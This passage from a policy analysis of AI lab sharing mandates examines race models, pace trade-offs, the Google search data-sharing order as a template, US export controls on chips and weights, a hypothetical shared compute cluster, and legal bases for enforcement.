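If both states merge their labs, a lead has more effect on which state wins. If only the home state merges, it gives up three separate chances of a lucky breakthrough while its rival keeps them, and its 12-month advantage disappears. To get back to 71 percent, the merged programme would have to finish about 11 months sooner than the separate labs. Pooling could save some of that time. In Gan's model, tripling compute shortens an 18-month takeoff by about 5.5 months.

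These figures give luck a very large role. At $\kappa = 0.3$, three independent attempts are worth less than four months instead of 14.6, and merging is much more attractive. The comparison also depends on what the labs merge. A mandate to share findings need not average out the labs' luck, since each lab can still pursue its own ideas and share the ones that work. The state then advances faster because it gets the best of three attempts at each step. A joint programme with a single research plan lacks that variety of ideas.

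### When labs stop fighting one another

If the national result is closer to the sum of the labs' efforts, a calmer home race could lead labs to put more effort into beating the foreign rival. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) models people in equal groups who divide their time between productive work, the contest within their group and the contest between groups. A group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts.

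Applied to $G$ states with $n$ labs in total, the model gives the share of effort each lab puts on average into the interstate contest as

$$y = \frac{r_s(G-1)}{r_h(n-G) + r_s(G-1) + 1}$$

where $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the decisiveness of the home and interstate contests. This is the version with constant returns to productive work, in which the contests decide how everything is divided. With two states, three labs in each and both contests at 1, each lab puts 67 percent of its effort into the home contest, 17 percent into the interstate contest and 17 percent into productive work. If both states halve $r_h$, the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent.

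A mandate in one state would change $r_h$ only there. Solving the model for that case gives a smaller increase, from 17 to 20 percent, but it occurs in both states, so the rival's labs also fight harder even though nothing has changed in their own country.

Conversely, members of a group in the model fight less among themselves when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. Münster notes that psychologists and anthropologists have documented this effect, often called group cohesion, but that there is much weaker evidence that peace within a group causes hostility to outsiders. A strong foreign rival might therefore reduce domestic rivalry somewhat even without a mandate.

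The timing of the contests also matters. Münster reviews earlier models in which groups fight each other first and divide the winnings later. Members hold back in the first contest because they expect to waste part of any gain fighting over it. A mandate that made the later division less wasteful would give them less reason to hold back, so these models also suggest that reducing domestic conflict could intensify the race between states.

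Münster assumes the two contests use different kinds of effort, as when a company's department lobbies head office while its staff compete for promotion. But an AI lab's capability research both wins customers from domestic competitors and keeps the state ahead of foreign rivals. A mandate that leads labs to do less of this research would also slow the state in the interstate race, unless the government or the labs made up the difference.

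### Slowing down while the rival keeps racing

Gan calculates what a country loses by slowing down if its rival does not. The leader starts six months ahead. The follower runs at full speed, learns from the leader by diffusion and builds safety knowledge half as fast. A catastrophe in either country harms both. As before, the numbers are for a scenario in which a single country developing at full speed has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

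Complete sharing would slow the labs to the common-rule pace, with 0.06 percent of compute going to capability research. At that pace the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The other options in the table all keep the leader ahead until it finishes.

| What the leading country does | Global risk | Part starting in the leader | Part starting in the follower | Global risk if both run to completion |
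|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Slowest constant pace that keeps the lead (0.85% of compute) | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Best constant pace (2.5%) | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

At the slowest pace, the leader takes 47 months, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. Most of the danger then comes from the follower, which reaches the same capability with half as much safety knowledge. The best constant pace balances the risk from the leader against the risk from the follower, but it leaves little margin, since at one point the leader could stop for only 2.9 months before the follower caught up.

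Extra safety research helps more than choosing the right pace. If the leader moves a quarter of its compute into safety while spending 5 percent on capability research, the risk falls to 41 percent. A government could combine a rule requiring this with a sharing mandate.

A mandate also gives the state little control over the pace. If partial sharing made the home contest half as decisive, labs would put about 8 percent of their compute into capability research, enough to stay ahead of this follower but more than the best constant pace. If sharing were complete, labs would slow too much, and the state would have to give them another reason to continue capability research, such as a research contract. Labs might also speed up on their own once they saw the rival catching up. Gan's model of the home race leaves out foreign rivals, so it cannot show by how much.

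The timing of the slowdown matters too. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that makes labs use older models for research. Both reduce the danger in the leading country when there is no rival, but when a rival is racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent and the older-model rule raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly late in the race, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous levels of capability. A mandate that took full effect only for the most advanced models might cause the same problem.

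The first global-risk column applies if the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If both countries complete takeoff, the slowest pace has the lowest risk in the table and the 12-month pause has one of the highest. Gan explains that a slower leader also gives the follower more time to build safety knowledge. Before choosing a pace, a planner would therefore have to judge whether winning the race would make the rival's AI safe.

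Leakage also affects the race between states. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 and reduces the risk with the longest possible pause from 29 to 18 percent. A mandate that increased diffusion would reduce that safety.

These calculations assume that the follower advances on a fixed schedule, whether the leader slows down or pulls ahead, so the model cannot show whether a mandate would make the follower race harder.

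### Whether a bigger lead would calm the race

Forethought considers how China might respond if all Western AI projects merged, which would go further than a sharing mandate. If the United States put all its compute into one project, it could move faster and build a larger lead over China. It could then slow down when AI becomes most dangerous, without being overtaken. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing overall.

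The logistic formula supports the idea but suggests that the effect is small unless the lead is very large. With $\kappa = 0.075$ and no leakage, one more month is worth 1.8 points at a six-month lead, 1.6 points at 11.5 months and 0.9 points at two years. If tripling compute added about 5.5 months to a six-month lead, the pressure would fall by only about an eighth.

Sharing compute also speeds up research only if the labs concentrate it, and a mandate that moves chips from the leader to smaller labs disperses it. In Gan's model, a lab that loses half of its compute does research at about 71 percent of its former pace. If the country's position depends on its best lab, such a mandate would shrink the lead that Forethought wants to build.

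Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. The main one is that China might speed up too, perhaps by merging its own projects, and might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. The lead would then stay the same or shrink, with both countries moving faster. A merged American project might also:

- become more bureaucratic and less innovative
- provoke China to slow it down by other means, such as a blockade of Taiwan
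- make it politically harder to pause, because the government would have justified the project as a way of beating China

Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging US AI projects would intensify the race with China. That guess could be wrong if China has too little compute to respond or if the United States merges its projects unusually well. A mandate that leaves the labs separate might alarm China less than a single national project, but it would also speed up US development less.

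Even if the lead did grow, the lagging state might not become more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states use technologies before they know how to control the risks, finds that a laggard waits until it catches up if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work finds that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. So a strategy that depends on a large lead works best against a rival that doesn't regard losing as a disaster.

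### The view that any slowdown is unaffordable

Many American politicians reject slowing down at all. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and argue against this view. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the country must accept the risks of imperfect alignment because moving too slowly is riskier. Senator Ted Cruz opposed European-style regulation, arguing that the United States must beat China by innovating faster. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that falling behind in AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

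Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. They also quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

On this view, a sharing mandate fails even if nothing leaks, because its purpose is to make labs hurry less. If a mandate cuts the leader's six-month lead to three months, the logistic formula gives a fall in its chance of winning from 61 to 56 percent at $\kappa = 0.075$, and from 86 to 71 percent at $\kappa = 0.3$. If half of any lead leaks anyway, the fall is about 3 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The slowdown therefore greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning only if a short lead nearly decides the race and leads do not leak much.

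Arbel and Tokson dispute both assumptions. They argue that AI competition has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon, so a temporary lead brings only a temporary advantage, and that AI knowledge spreads quickly. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rival too. Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those leads to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than AI methods.

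The point about o1 also limits what a state can achieve by keeping shared findings secret. If a product's success shows competitors which approach to pursue, some of the lead leaks when the product goes on sale, with or without a mandate. The mandate then causes less of the total leakage, and the state has less to gain from racing.

Self-improvement is the best reason to think that a short lead could be decisive. An AI that speeds up its own development might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because research usually has diminishing returns and chips and electricity would limit growth. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Some writers they cite believe that the first state to build an AI far more capable than humans could dominate the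 world, while others expect nuclear deterrence to survive or espionage to erase the advantage.

Belief in a decisive race can be dangerous even if the belief is false. Both works warn of a security dilemma, in which each state sees the other's defensive measures as a threat and responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues add that a state afraid of falling behind might strike first in a crisis, and that racing makes it more likely that nobody will control the resulting AI. They think China does not yet seem committed to racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American mandate that pools compute to beat China could prompt China to start racing, while one that mainly slows American labs would give China less reason to speed up.

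## Drafting the mandate: what is shared, with whom, and under which export controls

A mandate's terms largely determine whether it slows the domestic race without strengthening a rival. Drafters have to choose what labs share and who receives it, and fit both choices to export law, which already limits where chips and some kinds of technology can go.

### What labs would have to share

The table compares five things a law could require labs to share. It separates safety findings, such as ways to test or monitor a model, from capability findings, which make models stronger. The ratings are judgements based on the models and historical cases described above, not measurements.

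| What labs share | Effect on the home race | Leakage | Can the state withdraw it? | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Small, but makes each lab's work less dangerous | Certain if public, but often harmless or even useful | No | Little |
| Capability findings | Largest, if sharing is prompt and complete | Certain if public, moderate in a closed group | No | Its lead |
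| Model weights | Levels the labs at once, but a single transfer may restart the race | Highest | No | Its lead |
| Hosted access | Moderate, since the leader keeps its methods | Moderate, through distillation | Yes, except for answers already given | Some compute and some customers |
| Compute | Mixed, since it helps weaker labs and slows the leader | Lowest | Yes, except for models already trained | Compute, hour for hour |

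Sharing compute can weaken a country's position even if nothing leaks. Suppose labs A, B and C have 100 units of compute each, A is three months ahead, and the state orders A to give 10 units to each of the others. In Gan's model, research pace is proportional to the square root of compute. A slows to $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89 percent of its old pace, while B and C speed up to $\sqrt{1.1}$, or 105 percent. B and C take about 19 months to catch up with A. In the first year A makes only 10.7 months of progress, so a foreign rival whose pace hasn't changed gains 1.3 months on the country's best model.

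Sharing findings instead would let A keep all its compute. A might still choose to do less research, but that is the purpose of the mandate. A state that wants smaller labs to have more compute could buy them new chips, though chips are scarce and another buyer would have to wait.

Safety findings need their own rule because leaks may be beneficial. If a monitoring method leaks to a rival that knows less about safety, the risk could fall for both countries. The state could therefore require labs to publish most safety findings, which would also save it the work of guarding them.

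Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, however. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards can help attackers. A drafter could list what labs must publish, such as test results, incident reports and monitoring methods, and allow a delay while a lab fixes a flaw. Labs might also do less safety research once they can rely on one another's, so the mandate may need to require a minimum amount.

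A cautious draft would make safety findings public, limit capability findings to a closed group, and exclude model weights. Hosted access could be a fallback if a closed group seems too likely to leak.

### The Google search order as a model for choosing recipients

The United States already has a working example of a closed group. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share two sets of data with certain competitors, at the cost of supplying one more copy. The first set describes Google's index, the database of web pages it searches. For each page, it includes the address, a spam score, and when Google first saw and last visited the page. The second set is user data behind two of Google's ranking systems, which Google must provide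 at least twice during the six-year order. Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models. The shared data is closer to AI training data than to methods or model weights.

The order also includes a form of hosted access. For five years, a competitor can pass its users' searches to Google and show those users Google's results. In the first year it may do this for at most 40 percent of its annual US queries, and the cap then falls so that the competitor builds its own search technology. Only searches by human users in the United States qualify, not computer-generated queries. Google may also apply its ordinary limits on scraping.

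A hosted-access mandate for AI could borrow these limits, because distillation relies on large numbers of machine-generated prompts. They would be harder to apply, though, because AI agents routinely send automated requests for real users, and banning those requests would make the access useless for many products. A cap on each recipient's volume would be easier to check.

To receive anything, a company must be a "Qualified Competitor". It has to:

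- offer, or plan to offer, a search engine, search advertising or an AI product that answers general questions in the United States
- meet data security standards and accept regular audits
- show a plan to invest and compete
- pose no risk to US national security
- requalify every year

The order has no nationality test, so a foreign company can qualify if it does business in the American market. Companies must requalify every year, a check that Google requested and the government called red tape. Google argued that a company could qualify and then abandon its plan to compete while keeping the data. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta agreed, reasoning that an audit finds misuse only after it has happened. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

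Google also wanted the court to judge whether a recipient posed a national security risk. Mehta left that to the Justice Department and the states that sued, with advice from a technical committee. An AI mandate would need a more specialised authority, since state attorneys general have little access to intelligence on foreign labs. It would also need to define what counts as a national security risk, which the Google order does not do. Without a definition, a rejected applicant could argue about the meaning for months.

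The two measures also have opposite purposes. The Google order is meant to make recipients compete harder, so it requires a plan to compete and gradually reduces their reliance on Google's results. A sharing mandate is meant to make labs hurry less, so instead of a plan to compete, an AI law should require every recipient to share its own findings in return. This sharing should not taper off while the danger lasts.

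The judgment is a better guide to defining who must share. It covers Google's affiliates, including its AI lab DeepMind, because Mehta did not want Google to escape the order by moving work to a sister company. He defined AI products by what they do, rejecting Google's narrow definitions, which could have missed some new products, and the government's broad one, which would have covered almost any software that used AI. A mandate could similarly cover any company that trains models above a set capability, along with its affiliates.

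### What withdrawal can recover

Recipients of Google's data may not sell it or pass it on, and they may use it only to serve users of search engines, search advertising and AI products. If Google believes in good faith that a recipient has broken the terms for search results, it can act under the contract at once, as long as it tells the committee. Before cutting off search advertisements, Google must notify the government and wait while any dispute goes to court, for up to two weeks unless the judge steps in.

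An AI mandate involves the same choice. A leader with the power to suspend a competitor's access could stop a leak quickly, but it could also invent breaches to hold the competitor back. The advertising rule guards against that but causes a delay, which might be acceptable for hosted access if the regulator could limit the recipient's usage in the meantime.

Neither rule recovers data that a recipient has already copied. In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to postpone the sharing while it appealed, arguing that the sharing might expose trade secrets Google could not get back if it won, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May, saying the sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet show what harm it would do. He left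 Google free to ask again, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*.

Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the finding that it broke the law, and the government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both parties asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. In October, Google complained to the trial court that the government's proposed measures went beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

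The government filed its complaint against Google in October 2020, more than five years before the final judgment. A mandate that worked through antitrust suits would probably arrive too late to affect a lead measured in months. Congress could act without proving that a lab had broken the law, and it could have the regulator approve recipients before any lab had to share. But a lab would still go to court, and Google's trade-secret argument would be stronger there if the law covered weights. Starting with hosted access would weaken that argument, because a court could end the access if the lab won.

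### The European duty, where the sharer is foreign

The European Union makes Google share search data under its Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms. Article 6(11) requires a designated search company to give any other search engine provider, on request, data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. Google must anonymise personal data and offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Those terms leave more room to argue about price than the American rule does.

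The article has no national security condition or ownership test, which makes sense for a law that opens European markets to competition. The company that has to share is American, so Europe loses little if the data helps a competitor from a third country. The American order, by contrast, covers an American company that competes with foreign ones, and Mehta's court included a security test that both sides accepted.

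Google's first European dataset also shows how a company can comply with a sharing mandate and still share little. To protect privacy, Google included only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99 percent of queries, including the rare ones that small search engines most need. An AI lab could similarly cite security and release findings with too little detail to be useful. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share, how to anonymise it and whether AI chatbot providers may have it.

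If Europe applied the same approach to AI and ordered American labs to share with European developers, that would create a new route for leakage. A lab might then have to choose between a European order to share and an American export rule that forbids it. An American mandate should state which one prevails, so that labs don't have to resolve the conflict separately for each request.

### Publication, closed groups and foreign staff

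In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls that matter most for AI. These controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a lab in California releases controlled technology or source code to an employee who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats the release as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not cover releases to US permanent residents or refugees. For other foreign nationals, the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

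The export rules exempt published information, meaning information that anyone can get and freely pass on. Whether a company publishes its work or shares it within a closed group therefore affects whether export law applies. Suppose A must share a new training method. If A posts it online, export law no longer applies, and an engineer in Shanghai may use it as freely as one in Seattle. If A gives it only to B and C under a confidentiality agreement, the method remains subject to export law, and showing it to a foreign engineer at B or C may count as an export.

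Whether that export needs a licence depends on whether the government controls the technology for that country. Most AI training methods are not on the control list. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to JD Supra (2025). On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. BIS formally removed the control on November 19, 2026, without ever having enforced it.

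Even that control covered only closed weights, so a law requiring labs to publish their weights would have removed the models from its scope. Now that the control is gone, a closed-group mandate cannot rely on export law to keep weights or methods in the country. The confidentiality agreement would have to keep them there, unless the government created a new control for material shared under the mandate.

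A new export control on the shared methods would also apply to the labs that receive them. Suppose labs A, B and C each have 1,000 researchers, a tenth of whom are citizens of countries that the control covers. Before the mandate, only A, the leader, holds the controlled methods, and it needs licences for 100 people. Afterwards the three labs need licences for 300, and B and C have to build compliance systems from scratch. If licences take three months, foreign researchers at B and C receive A's findings three months late, which restores part of A's lead.

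A lab cannot solve this by hiring only US citizens. Export law treats permanent residents and refugees like citizens, and American employment law generally bars employers from rejecting them for not being citizens. Keeping foreign researchers away from the shared findings would also push some of them to leave, perhaps for Chinese labs. A better rule would probably limit each finding to the people who need it and vet them individually, whatever their nationality. The atomic access permits of the 1950s worked somewhat like this.

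### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

BIS said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company did not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users who could not download it. Chinese labs could therefore use the cloud to rent chips that they were not allowed to buy.

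The rule of November 19 narrows this. Its stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, which is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips at roughly 15,800 units each.

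Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the rule, because BIS adds up the compute of data centres networked to work as one. The rule also applies when a data centre's use changes after it receives its chips. Operators that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold would still let a Chinese lab fine-tune or distill a frontier model, but not train one from scratch. At 35 percent of peak speed, 760 H200s would perform about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a year. They would need 12 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, the amount of training above which the 2025 control on model weights applied.

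The rule is about chips, and Wiley notes that it does not entirely overturn the earlier position on remote access. Selling foreign users answers from a model on an American server may still not count as an export. The labs' own terms of service therefore largely govern hosted access, the form most open to distillation.

### Foreign owners, allies and overseas sites

A company's own location matters less and less in export law. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when they go to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if that subsidiary operates elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS looks to the ultimate parent company (Holland & Knight, 2026). But these rules cover only exports, so they do not stop a Chinese-owned developer from buying chips in the United States.

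Anthropic uses a different test, based on ownership. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in China or other restricted regions (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese companies had been setting up subsidiaries abroad to use American models, while Chinese law could still force them to share data with the state. He asked Congress and the administration to consider limits for the whole sector. Anthropic would gain from such limits because they would also bind its competitors, but a recipient under a mandate could use the same loophole he describes.

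A company that is 30 percent Chinese-owned would pass the BIS and Anthropic tests but might fail the Google order's broader test of national security risk. An AI mandate could set a fixed ownership limit, which companies can check for themselves, and let the regulator reject companies below it. The fixed limit should not depend on existing blacklists. BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates in September 2025, but then suspended the extension. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

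Even a purely domestic mandate will spread findings to allied countries. Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, so findings that Anthropic shared with Google would soon reach British staff. Excluding them would leave Google unable to use much of what it received. The 2025 rule broadly exempted companies from 18 close allies, and a mandate could start from a similar list. It would also have to control what those companies pass on, since China could more easily obtain the findings through an ally with weaker controls.

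Overseas data centres need separate treatment because export controls can also depend on where the chips are. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that they might be diverted. It exempts deliveries to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States, but the exporter has to report them.

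### Selling chips at home first

A state can get more compute to its smaller developers without taking any from the leading one by requiring chipmakers to serve domestic buyers before foreign ones. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal led by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final law in December 2025. Nvidia had opposed it and denied that foreign sales left American customers short of chips.

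A weaker condition of this kind took effect the following month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets BIS consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that the order will not divert factory capacity from American customers. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Buyers must also meet remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

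These rules could support a mandate but not replace it. The biggest domestic buyers are the leading labs and their cloud partners, so a rule that only puts Americans first could widen their advantage over smaller labs. To narrow the gap, the law would have to reserve part of the supply for recipients or give them credit to buy it. Priority also cannot increase the supply of chips. Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require and that three firms make nearly all the high-speed memory.

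Domestic-first rules should also slow China a little. If they cut its compute by a fifth, its own research would slow by about 11 percent under Gan's square-root rule. With a six-month lead, that would lengthen China's catch-up time from 12 months to 12.7 in the simple catch-up formula. A mandate that doubled diffusion would shorten it by nearly four months, so a domestic-first rule could not make up for a leaky mandate.

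### A shared cluster with four recipients

Suppose the government pays for a cluster of 20,000 H200s and divides access to it among four companies. An American lab with many foreign researchers gets 12,000 chips. An American start-up that is 30 percent owned by a Chinese fund gets 3,000, the US subsidiary of a French developer gets 4,000, and the US subsidiary of a Chinese company gets 1,000. The American operator can build the cluster in Texas or Malaysia.

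| Recipient | Cluster in Texas | Cluster in Malaysia | What the mandate must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lab with foreign staff | No chip licence | No licence for remote use | Which staff see findings shared by others |
| Start-up, 30% Chinese-owned | No chip licence | No licence for remote use | Limits on foreign ownership |
| French developer's subsidiary | No chip licence | No licence for remote use, but may complicate the exemption for US users | Which allies qualify |
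| Chinese company's subsidiary | Export rules appear not to apply | Licence needed, since 1,000 chips exceed the limit | Whether to admit it at all |

Export law is more useful to the planner for data centres in Malaysia than for those in Texas. The November rule controls chips through licences to send them abroad or transfer them there, so it appears not to cover a Chinese-owned tenant of a data centre in the United States. Unless the mandate has its own ownership test, that tenant could legally use more compute on a domestic cluster than it could rent overseas without a licence.

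In Malaysia, the operator could avoid the licence for remote use by cutting the Chinese subsidiary to 700 chips, or about 11 million units. If a second Chinese-owned company then took 100 chips, the total would be 12.6 million units, and the operator would probably need a licence, because the limit appears to cover all such customers together. It would probably also need one if a Chinese company bought the start-up, whose 3,000 chips come to 47 million units. With only a yearly check like the one in the Google order, the sale could go unnoticed for months, so recipients should have to report a change of owner before it takes effect.

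A company that runs its own code on the cluster learns nothing about another lab's methods, provided the operator keeps the tenants apart. This releases no technology, so foreign researchers' use of the cluster is not a deemed export. But if the leader's training code comes installed on the machines, every tenant's staff could read it, and any export control on that code would apply to each of them. If the leader instead put a finished model on the cluster that tenants could query but not download, BIS's long-standing view suggests that this would not be an export, though the tenants could still distill the model.

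The operator could give each company compute on the same terms and put shared findings in a separate system, open only to vetted people. The Chinese subsidiary would then have no access to the findings even if it kept its chips, and the American lab's foreign researchers could start using the cluster before they were cleared to read the findings.

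## Enforcing the mandate

A regulator that runs a pool of findings or a shared cluster needs the legal power to make the leading lab contribute and a way to tell whether the lab has. American law has several sources of that power, but Congress wrote none of them with AI labs in mind.

### What the labs have already promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the voluntary baseline. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these commitments requires a company to share its findings, models or compute with another.

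President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). An executive order in June was also voluntary, inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

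Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could later help enforce a mandate, because they will already have access to the labs.

Labs are unlikely to share many capabilities with competitors voluntarily. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect even voluntary reporting to the government to be insufficient as labs stand to lose more from transparency, and they want officials to plan a mandatory version. A lab would lose much more by giving a competitor its best training method than by reporting to an agency.

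### The bills before Congress

None of the three main AI bills appears to require developers to share with one another. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Developers would owe these duties to the government, the verifier and the public, and could remove trade secrets from what they publish.

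Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-led that version, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues compare the new text with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, and mention no duty to share in any of the three. MONITOR would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

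SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, or how many inputs it uses to develop them. Such limits would slow the domestic race more directly than sharing. In Gan's model, a common limit on research and complete sharing lead to the same pace, but a limit doesn't give a lab's findings to anyone else. To enforce a limit on capability growth, the government would have to measure that growth, which is harder than counting chips.

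The bill closest to a sharing mandate would let labs share information but not require them to. Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced it in July to settle how antitrust law applies when labs exchange information on the risks of frontier models. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026).

Legislation is also slow. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario.

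### Where the power to order sharing could come from

A new statute would be the firmest legal basis for a mandate. Congress has required companies to share with competitors before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002. A statute on AI could cover every lab above a certain size, set the price of sharing and name the regulator.

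The president could act sooner under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence. It allows the government to put its own contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities. This language covers compute well but research findings poorly, because the act mentions technical information only as something that accompanies the use of materials. To control how a good is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. A president trying to calm a commercial race would struggle to show this.

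President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make labs report large training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting to an agency is a much smaller burden on a lab than supplying its competitors. If the act did not cover a sharing order, the president probably could not rely on an emergency alone to issue one, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

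Courts can order sharing in antitrust cases, as they did with Xerox and Google, but only after a company has broken the law or agreed to settle, and having the best model is not an offence. In a 2004 case about telephone networks, the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest and that judges are poorly suited to setting its terms. An order would bind only the defendant, so the other labs could keep their findings private.

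The government can also attach conditions to its money. The CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, restricted subsidised chipmakers from expanding in China for ten years. A similar condition could require any lab that sells to the government to join a sharing pool. But a lab can turn the money down. Egan and colleagues put planned AI investment by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft at up to $320 billion in 2025, and the private sector owns almost 94 percent of American compute. Export licences give the government control over chips going abroad but little control over chips that stay in the country.

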